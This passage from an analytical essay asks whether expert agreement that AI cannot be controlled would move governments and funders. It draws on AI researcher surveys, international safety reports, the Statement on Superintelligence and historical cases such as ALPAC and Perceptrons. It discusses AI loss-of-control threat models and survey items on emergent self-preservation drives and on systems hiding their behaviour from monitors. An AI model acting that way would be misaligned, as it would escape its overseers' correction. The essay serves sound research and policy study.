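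A signed letter lists only the people who agreed with it. Nobody knows how many experts read it and declined to sign, so most of the field could oppose a letter with thousands of signatures.

People also infer agreement from *silence in the literature*, assuming that somebody would have published any objection. Yampolskiy relies on silence when he points out that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable. But the literature may seem silent because researchers agree, because nobody has looked into the question, or because an objection appeared in a journal that few people read.

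### When governments listen to experts

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, tried to explain which groups of experts governments listen to. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called such a group an epistemic community. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share:

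1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
3. standards for judging evidence;
4. a policy project that they think will make people better off.

Shared causal beliefs distinguish an epistemic community from a lobby. In the dispute over whaling, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, but the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on.

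Such a community has the most influence when officials understand an issue too poorly to know where their own interests lie. Officials often don't realize this until a crisis or an alarming scientific report disrupts their habits. The experts then need bureaucratic power, which means posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats. Even then, the balance of power among states limits what they can achieve.

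One of Haas's examples comes close to the outcome described in the four-step argument. Governments had been trying to coordinate their policies on commodity trade, but the effort collapsed after new research persuaded specialists that cooperation would bring no joint gains. This shows that a negative finding can end a project, but these governments learned that they had nothing to gain, whereas AI developers expect to gain a great deal.

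Haas also notes that states have often reacted differently to the same expert evidence, and cites a comparison of how Britain and the United States assessed the cancer risk from the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. When experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the policy. Haas says explicitly that a consensus need not be true, so his theory predicts whose advice governments will take, whether or not the advice is right. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most later research looked at single cases and at groups of scientists. That makes it hard to say how often experts who meet Haas's conditions succeed in shaping policy.

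Researchers who work on AI control already meet some of the conditions. Officials are uncertain about the subject, and governments have set up bodies that employ specialists in it, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But the surveys suggest that AI experts as a whole lack shared causal beliefs.

### What the surveys asked

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), asked about catastrophe. It collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group of respondents were asked about human *inability to control* future AI systems causing the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent.

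Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Perhaps mentioning control made the danger easier to imagine. A difference of a few words doubled the median, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

The 10 per cent figure also does not measure belief that control is impossible. A researcher who is certain that nobody could control a superintelligence might still give a low figure because she expects that nobody will build one, while another who thinks control is achievable might give a high figure because he expects companies to be careless.

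A smaller survey came nearer to the question of control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a large machine-learning conference, and collected 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These five statements bear most directly on control and danger:

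| Statement | All who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
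| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought they could always turn a system off also tended to think that AI would have no goals of its own and that others exaggerated the risks. Those who expected AI to have drives towards self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

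The sample can't support precise claims. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this one was not random, since nine out of ten people did not reply. The averages for safety researchers are all exact sevenths, which suggests the column is based on seven people.

The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Concern could equally lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

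The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about policy in the survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70 per cent of the 475 respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there were mechanisms to make it fully safe and controllable. Some may have thought that control was likely, and others that only more research would reveal how to achieve it.

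None of these three surveys included a question about whether control is impossible. A useful question would have to specify the system and define control. It would also have to separate "nobody can guarantee control" from "nobody will manage it in practice", because a researcher who accepts Rice's theorem could agree with the first and reject the second. The survey would also need to include a question about whether respondents had read the proofs.

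### What the assessment reports agree on

The best-known assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had about 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The listed nominators include China and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. The report covers loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. Expert opinion on how likely this is "varies greatly". Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

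In the report, Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold at once. A system would need sufficient *capabilities*, such as hiding its behaviour and carrying out long plans. It would need a *propensity* to use them against people's wishes, either because someone told it to or because training gave it the wrong goals. And people would have to *deploy* it with enough access to do damage. Experts can agree about any one of these conditions and still differ widely about the total risk.

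This also explains why an impossibility theorem might leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The theorems in the previous section concern what people can verify or guarantee. They are little help in predicting how soon developers will build capable systems, what goals those systems will have or who will connect them to a power grid.

The report judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By July 2026, another international group had taken a more urgent tone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI behaviour that undermines control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

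The Singapore document records agreement on what to study, not on whether AI can be controlled. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect them, clear red lines for dangerous capabilities, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. An expert who thinks control is achievable can endorse all of these, and so can one who fears it isn't and wants to find out. This makes it much easier for experts who disagree about control to agree on a research agenda than to settle the question itself.

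In both documents, the contributors limit their own authority. The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies and says it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its individual contributors or the governments that supported it. The Singapore group says its consensus is "not a policy document".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published a letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, that would give scientific consensus a formal role in policy. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports development and scientists reach a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". One copy of the page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

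The AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which carries the launch announcement, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the American joint chiefs of staff. A coalition like this can attract a politician's attention, but its size is little guide to the balance of scientific opinion. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the agreement when he announced that "experts want to ban it". Many experts do, but the 70 per cent in the scientific society's survey did not want to halt even research.

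The signatories do not agree about control either. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, the condition for lifting the prohibition could never be met. Bengio spoke of finding out scientifically how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, which assumes that this might be possible. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. All three could sign because the Statement leaves open whether control is possible.

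### How the default rule decides

The Statement would allow development only after experts agreed that it was safe. Current practice in most places is closer to the reverse, with companies free to develop a system unless someone has established that it is unacceptably dangerous. When experts are divided, the default rule therefore determines whether development can proceed.

Suppose that 20 per cent of experts say people could control superintelligence, 30 per cent say they couldn't, and 50 per cent are unsure. If "broad consensus" means 80 per cent, neither side is close to it. Development would then be illegal under a rule of "banned until agreed safe" but legal under "allowed until agreed unsafe", even though expert opinion is the same in both cases.

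| Controllable / uncontrollable / unsure | Banned until agreed safe | Allowed until agreed unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 50 | Banned | Allowed |
| 20 / 70 / 10, after a theorem persuades most of the unsure | Banned | Allowed |
| 20 / 80 / 0, after it persuades all of them | Banned | Banned |
| 80 / 10 / 10, after someone finds a convincing method of control | Allowed, if the public agrees | Allowed |

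An impossibility result matters most under the permissive rule, where it changes the law only if every unsure expert in this example accepts it. Under the Statement's rule, the experts' uncertainty is enough to keep the ban in place. A theorem would still make the ban begin to look permanent, and some people who had accepted it as temporary might stop supporting it.

Hardin reports that in the institute's own poll of Americans, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The poll did not settle what would count as agreement.

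### Who counts, and who announces the result

Expert opinion on AI control depends heavily on whom one asks. The few safety researchers in Field's survey rejected the idea that people can always switch AI off far more firmly than the academics did. They might be right because they have studied the problem, but they might also have chosen the subject because they were already worried. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, argues that most AI researchers are experts only in their own branch of the field, just as a software developer is not necessarily a security expert. That is reasonable, but counting only safety specialists would let a small, self-selected group decide for everyone, while counting anyone with a paper in machine learning would give equal weight to people who had never considered the question. Experts at AI companies know the systems best but also have the most to lose from a prohibition.

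The Statement is a petition, unlike the bills to ban superintelligence that legislators introduced in 2026, and it doesn't name anyone to declare that a consensus exists. The bodies behind the two international reports are the obvious candidates, but they have disclaimed any such role. If a government gave one of them the power to lift a ban, companies would have a reason to influence who sits on that body, and opponents would have a reason to withhold agreement. With an 80 per cent threshold, 21 per cent of the panel could keep the ban in place indefinitely or, under the permissive rule, keep development legal indefinitely.

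The Statement's wording is also a problem because it requires agreement that development *will be done* safely and controllably. Scientists might establish that a control method works, but safe development also depends on whether companies use it properly. The institute also gives two definitions of the superintelligence it wants to prohibit. The Statement's page describes it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement uses "most", which would cover weaker systems.

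A more basic objection is that scientists can't observe a superintelligence until someone has built one. Supporters could answer that engineers often establish safety from theory and from tests on smaller systems, and that a developer who can't do this should not proceed. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, but that leaves open whether experiments on weaker systems could ever persuade 80 per cent of experts.

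### Whether news of a consensus changes minds

The third step of the four-step argument requires officials, and probably voters, to respond once experts agree. Most of the experimental evidence comes from climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points on average. According to the researchers' gateway belief model, this change strengthens people's belief in climate change and their worry about it, which raises their support for action.

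Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that the later links were missing, because people who had read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about the climate or their support for action. Van der Linden and his co-authors replied that small effects can pass along the chain even when a direct comparison does not detect them, and later reported supporting results from more than 6,000 people. Another criticism is that people who have just read "97 per cent" may simply repeat the number when asked how many scientists agree.

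A larger international test found the same falling-off. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, gave the message to online samples totalling 10,527 people. They measured its effects in standard deviations, a unit that makes different scales comparable:

| Outcome | Effect of the 97 per cent message |
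|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change (several measures) | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05, possibly zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who saw the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 per cent of the control group. At 0.10, the figure is 54 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. A second message, which added that scientists agree that climate change is a crisis, worked no better. The messages had more effect on people who trusted climate scientists less.

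These figures give little reason to expect an announcement to transform opinion about AI, especially since climate scientists had a 97 per cent consensus to announce. They don't rule out larger effects, though. Many people had already heard the climate message, whereas a proof about AI would be new, and the experiments tested one brief exposure rather than years of news coverage. The experiments also studied the public, while Haas's account is about officials who seek advice because they don't know what to do.

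Field ran a related experiment in which AI experts read one of four passages between two rounds of the same questions. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but there was no clear effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, whereas a reliable test for an effect of 0.10 would need roughly 1,600 per group. The experiment could therefore have detected a large change of mind but not a modest one. It also tested arguments, without telling participants what other experts believed.

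### A proof that physicists accepted too soon

Even a widely accepted proof may not show what people think it shows. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists wondered whether particles carry further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many physicists took to be a proof that no hidden-variable theory was possible.

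In quantum mechanics, the average values of two quantities A and B add up to the average value of A + B, even when nobody can measure A and B on the same particle at once. Von Neumann's proof depends on the assumption that this would also hold if hidden variables fixed every value.

Physicists can measure an electron's spin along either of two directions at right angles, and in suitable units each measurement gives +1 or −1. They can also measure the sum of the two quantities by setting the apparatus halfway between the directions, and the result is always about +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2). If hidden variables fix the results for a particular electron, its average for each quantity is the fixed value, so on von Neumann's assumption the two values must add up to the value of the sum. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, which seems to rule out hidden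 variables.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that von Neumann had not justified the assumption. It holds in quantum mechanics for the averages that physicists observe, but whether it also holds for particles sorted by their hidden variables was the point in dispute, so the argument was circular. She published in an obscure philosophical journal, and physicists overlooked her objection for decades. Anyone who judged by the lack of objections in the physics literature would have concluded that the proof was secure.

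In 1952 David Bohm constructed a hidden-variable theory that reproduced the predictions of quantum mechanics, although the proof had supposedly ruled out any such theory. Many physicists still took little notice. John Bell's analysis, published in 1966, finally made the flaw in the proof widely known. The three spin measurements need different settings of the apparatus, so the three fixed values have to add up only on average over many electrons, not for each one. Bell gave a simple model of a single spin that meets this requirement.

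Scholars still disagree about how much von Neumann was to blame. Some think he meant to rule out only a restricted class of theories and his readers overstated the result. The algebra was correct, so checking it line by line would not have exposed the problem. A reader had to ask whether the assumption was true of electrons, much as a reader of the containment proof has to ask whether a real AI system would run arbitrary programs.

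Bell proved an impossibility theorem of his own in 1964. It rules out hidden variables only if what someone does to one particle cannot instantly affect another far away. Because he stated that condition explicitly, physicists could argue about it, and experimenters could test the predictions that followed from it.

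## Research funding after experts declared a goal out of reach

In the third step of the four-step argument, funders and governments act on a result that experts have accepted. This step is easiest to test with research funders, because they can act by letting a grant run out. In the 1960s, American agencies withdrew most of their money from machine translation and neural networks, two fields that prominent experts had called unpromising. Japan's government, however, kept an earthquake alarm system for twenty years after leading seismologists had argued that nobody could predict earthquakes.

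### Machine translation

In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver sent about two hundred acquaintances a memorandum suggesting that computers could translate. Many words have several meanings, but Weaver thought a machine could find the right one by examining enough of the surrounding words. American agencies that wanted to read Soviet science paid for research on machine translation throughout the 1950s.

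Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that the field's main goal, translation as good as a qualified human's with no human help, was out of reach for the foreseeable future. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, describes a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen. The story doesn't state this, so a program that examines only the words has no basis for choosing between the two meanings.

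Neighbouring words can even mislead. A program might translate "pen" into French as *plume*, a writing pen, whenever "inkstand" appears nearby. That would be correct for a pen in an inkstand but wrong for an inkstand in a pen, where "pen" means an enclosure. Bar-Hillel argued that Weaver's method works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the knowledge it needed. He thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs can infer, when needed, that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

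Bar-Hillel called his argument a demonstration and claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could handle the sentence. But he had shown only that the known methods failed and that he couldn't think of a better one, so this was an infeasibility judgement. He admitted that such sentences might be rare and that a whole scientific article might contain none. As long as some occurred, though, a service that promised human quality would need a human editor to correct the output. He wanted researchers to stop requiring full automation and build partly automatic systems, which they already understood. He complained that they had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for something better.

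Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had already removed. A program might cut the possible readings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and its makers might think they had nearly finished. He expected the remaining cases to take many times the effort already spent, and thought a few per cent could not be resolved with any amount of effort.

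Other experts accepted the argument gradually. Bar-Hillel (1962) still described the sceptics as "a small but apparently growing minority". Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who had worked on machine translation, broadly agreed with the critique. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, accepted that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately, but was convinced that researchers would eventually achieve this.

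These doubts had no clear effect on funding, according to the spending records in the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966). The National Science Foundation put $6.6 million into the field between 1954 and 1965, about three quarters of it in grants dated 1961 or later. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then rose to a peak of just over $2 million in 1964.

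### The ALPAC report

*Language and Machines* is better known as the ALPAC report, after the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee that wrote it. The Academy set up the committee because the NSF, the Department of Defense and the CIA, which were paying for the research, wanted advice. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, and Oettinger was a member.

The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. It found that nobody had done this for general scientific writing and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University had to resort to human editing, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In a test with Russian physics papers, readers of unedited machine output worked 21 per cent more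 slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Comprehension of the edited output was still 13 per cent lower.

Much of the committee's case rested on cost and demand rather than on what machines could achieve. An Air Force unit was paying $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33 for human translation. About 500 translators had registered for work with the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote. It thought sudden success very unlikely but accepted that nobody could rule it out, and said a pressing need might have changed its attitude.

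The committee also wanted research to continue. It recommended that the government support both practical aids for human translators and computational linguistics as a science. Some of Pierce's colleagues feared that people who read the report in isolation would cut linguistics research too, so at their request he suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it.

The committee put past federal spending at $19.8 million over roughly a decade. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, thinks this is too high because it includes computer equipment, work in Britain and linguistics that had little to do with translation. He estimates that American research on machine translation received nearer $12–13 million (Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*).

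After the report, most of the funding ended. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) describes "the virtual elimination of government support", and Hutchins says that substantial American funding ended for some twenty years. Winfred Lehmann, who had a personal stake as the leader of a project at the University of Texas, similarly recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding stopped abruptly and that the NSF then ignored the subject until 1985.

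But the committee cannot have caused all of the decline. Hutchins points out that projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972, and Lehmann's group until 1975. The Air Force and the Oak Ridge laboratory kept using their translation systems daily, and Troike says that scientists at Oak Ridge preferred the machine to a human translator when given the choice. Troike defended the field but thought the cut was timely, because the existing programs had done all they could with the computers and linguistics of the day.

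The committee had considered only the American government's need to read Russian, as Hutchins complains, yet the public and other scientists took its report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. Jonathan Slocum took over the Texas project in 1979, after it had restarted with money from the German company Siemens. He recalls in *Later Years* that he knew almost nothing about machine translation when he arrived, despite a good education in computational linguistics. He gradually found out why, and he remembers the committee as having judged the applications infeasible. The difference between "not needed and not imminent" and "infeasible" had little practical importance for someone deciding whether to enter the field.

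Bar-Hillel's judgement was a good forecast for the next few decades. It eventually failed because programs that learn from enormous quantities of text acquire much of the knowledge he thought nobody could supply, and they now usually choose the right meaning of "pen". These programs are neural networks, which American funders had also given up on in the 1960s.

### Neural networks and *Perceptrons*

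A neural network consists of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, used money from the Office of Naval Research to develop one called the perceptron. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book proved that simple perceptrons cannot perform certain tasks.

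The part of a simple perceptron that learns is a threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that someone wants a unit to compute exclusive-or, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b*, they have to satisfy four inequalities:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
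2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *a* > *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *b* > *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*. This contradicts the fourth, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the unit.

Minsky and Papert then studied a more powerful machine, in which many fixed detectors each examine part of a picture and one threshold unit weighs their outputs. They proved that this machine cannot tell whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd unless at least one detector examines every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the machine needs detectors that examine more points as the picture gets larger.

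The reason is clearest when each detector covers only a small patch. A figure can be made of three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other goes down. No detector covers both ends, so the amount each link adds to the total doesn't depend on the other link's position. The threshold unit would therefore have to compute exclusive-or again, with "up" and "down" in place of 0 and 1.

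A second layer of units solves the original exclusive-or problem. One unit detects when both inputs are 1. Another adds the inputs, subtracts twice the first unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result is more than one half. Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with several layers could solve such problems, but they had no good method of training them. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about multilayer networks. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called testing that judgement an important research problem. The quotation appears in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the fullest history of the dispute.

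### Whether the book ended the funding

According to the usual story, *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert retells this as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White so her jealous sister can keep the Defense Department's research money.

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the funding had ended before the book came out. Bernard Widrow had already moved from neural networks to adaptive signal processing for antennas and telephones. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched from neural networks to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't raise enough for the large machines he wanted. The Office of Naval Research made grants of about $40,000 to $50,000, whereas the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer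 hundreds of thousands or millions, and ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book.

Denicoff and his former colleague Marshall Yovits were defending their own office's decisions about twenty years later, so they had a motive to treat the decline as inevitable. Yovits said that a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. But the closure of the Stanford group supports the dates they gave. Funding was also tightening for other reasons. The growth of federal science budgets slowed from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget then limited defence funding to research with a direct military use, and a colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell blamed it for the loss of his grants.

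Despite the dates, Minsky and Papert could have influenced funders before their book was published, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Papert admitted in his essay that they had written the book partly because they thought research money was being wasted on neural networks. Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in a dispute that neural network researchers were already losing.

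Minsky and Papert's book probably did more to keep funding from returning than to cause its initial loss. Few researchers were left who could answer it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, and pointed to promising work on machines with more layers. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the following year. As symbolic AI acquired its own laboratories and students, people came to believe that the theorems about one trainable layer had ruled out neural networks in general. In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributes this official reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which gained legitimacy from it. Readers had applied the theorems to networks that didn't meet their assumptions, much as physicists had overextended von Neumann's proof.

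The theorems in *Perceptrons* are still correct, but Minsky and Papert's intuition about networks with several layers was wrong. The best-known evidence came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called back-propagation. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the error in the output. The method works backwards from that error to calculate how to adjust the weights in every layer, and developers use it to train today's large language models.

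In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. He reported in 1973 that it had mostly failed to deliver what its supporters had promised. He emphasised that methods which worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Most British universities then lost support for AI research. Like the ALPAC committee, Lighthill gave an expert's assessment of a field's prospects, and the council accepted it without a mathematical proof.

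### Earthquake prediction in Japan

In the mid-1970s, Japanese seismologists warned, based on the intervals between past earthquakes, that a magnitude 8 earthquake was due in the Tokai region, around Shizuoka on the Pacific coast. The government responded in 1978 with the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act, on the assumption that scientists could detect the earthquake coming. The Japan Meteorological Agency monitored its instruments day and night for signs that the fault had begun to slip. If it found any, the prime minister would announce that the earthquake would strike within about three days, trains across the region would stop, and schools and banks would close.

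Robert Geller, an American seismologist at the University of Tokyo, was the programme's most persistent critic. In 1997 he and three colleagues argued in a *Science* article, "Earthquakes cannot be predicted", that more than a century of research had found no reliable warning sign. They also gave a physical reason: every large earthquake begins as a small one, and whether it keeps growing depends on fine details of stress and rock over a large volume underground, which nobody can measure. If so, a disastrous earthquake might at first look just like one that will soon die out.

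Geller (2019), in *The 'Imminent' Nankai Trough Mega Quake*, concedes that nobody can prove earthquake prediction impossible. The claim that it is out of reach is therefore a judgement of infeasibility, with no physical law behind it like the conservation law that rules out perpetual motion. Other seismologists disputed the claim in the late 1990s, arguing that a poor record so far was no reason to stop looking.

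Japan's earthquakes provided most of the later evidence. Major earthquakes struck Kobe in 1995, the Tohoku coast in 2011 and Kumamoto in 2016, and none of them was predicted. The expected Tokai earthquake had not come by 2017, and no prime minister had ever issued the alarm. After Kobe, the government replaced its headquarters for promoting earthquake prediction with one for promoting earthquake research, but it kept the alarm system.

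In 2017 a government panel gave up its central assumption that earthquakes could be predicted reliably. The Japan Times reported that the panel considered it difficult to predict an earthquake "with a high degree of certainty" and called for a review of the measures that relied on such predictions. Geller's translation has the panel calling reliable prediction "impossible", but the Japanese word, *konnan*, means "difficult". He says the officials chose vague language to disguise a retreat. He also accuses the government and its scientists of lying for forty years about the prospects for prediction, though the record could look the same if they had sincerely believed in the programme.

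The panel put off deciding what to do about the Act. The Japan Times argued that the government should repeal it and spend the money and staff time on preparing for earthquakes that come without warning. But in 2019 Geller found the Act still in force. It still required the state to observe the ground to predict a large earthquake, and allowed the prime minister to declare an emergency on the agency's advice.

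In practice, the agency stopped using the Tokai alarm in November 2017 and began to issue information about the whole Nankai Trough, an undersea trench that runs from Shizuoka to Kyushu. Under the rules in place since 2019, the agency consults experts after a strong earthquake or unusual movement along the trough. If an earthquake of about magnitude 8 has broken part of the fault, the agency issues a warning, and people who could not escape a tsunami in time leave their homes for a week. After a smaller earthquake of at least magnitude 7, it issues an advisory, and people stay at home but check their supplies and escape routes.

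The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Worldwide, only about one in several hundred earthquakes of that size is followed within a week by one of magnitude 8 or more nearby. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida nevertheless cancelled a trip to Central Asia, some towns closed their beaches, and railways ran trains more slowly. No great earthquake followed, and the government ended the special precautions after a week. In January 2025 the agency investigated another earthquake in the same area and decided against an advisory.

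A quiet week was by far the most likely outcome, so it doesn't show that the advisory was a mistake. Checking the odds would take hundreds of advisories. The new system is at least more modest than the old one. It gives people a slightly raised probability after something has happened, and the case for it is reasonable, since a magnitude 7 earthquake occurred off Tohoku two days before the disaster of 2011. But the government still treats the Nankai Trough as a special threat, with an official forecast in 2019 of an 80 per cent chance of a great earthquake within thirty years. Geller also rejects such forecasts. He points out that the earthquakes at Kobe, Tohoku and Kumamoto struck areas that the official hazard map had not marked as especially dangerous.

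### Why the responses differed

| | Machine translation | Neural networks | Earthquake prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main expert claim | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Geller and colleagues, 1997 |
| Delay before funders or officials acted | 6 years | None; most of the money went first | 20 years |
| What experts had established | Known methods could not resolve some ambiguities, and the output saved no money | One trainable layer cannot perform certain tasks | Nobody had found a reliable warning sign |
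| What others concluded | The whole field was hopeless | Networks with more layers were hopeless too | Officially, very little until 2017 |
| Who depended on the goal | Research groups and a few users | A few small groups with a powerful rival | A national agency with duties under an Act |

The quality of the experts' arguments does not explain why some took longer than others to affect funding. *Perceptrons* contains the only theorems in the table, but most of the money had gone before it was published. Geller's judgement has held up best of the three but took longest to have any effect. These are famous cases, so they can't show how often funders ignore or obey experts, but they suggest some reasons why officials moved quickly or slowly.

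The American agencies could easily abandon machine translation because they wanted to read Russian papers, and human translators would do the work for less money. ARPA also had another kind of AI to fund. Japan's officials had no other way to give the public three days' notice of an earthquake, and admitting that prediction was infeasible would have left the Meteorological Agency with a legal duty it couldn't perform. An institution that depends on a goal has reason to demand more evidence before giving it up, and it usually employs many of the experts the government would consult.

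In both American cases, people concluded much more than the experts had shown. Campaigners for a proof about AI might welcome a similar exaggeration, since a funder could hear "no procedure can check every program" and conclude that advanced AI is uncontrollable. But developers could easily attack that exaggeration, or any new claim of impossibility, by pointing to machine translation and neural networks, which both succeeded after experts had written them off.

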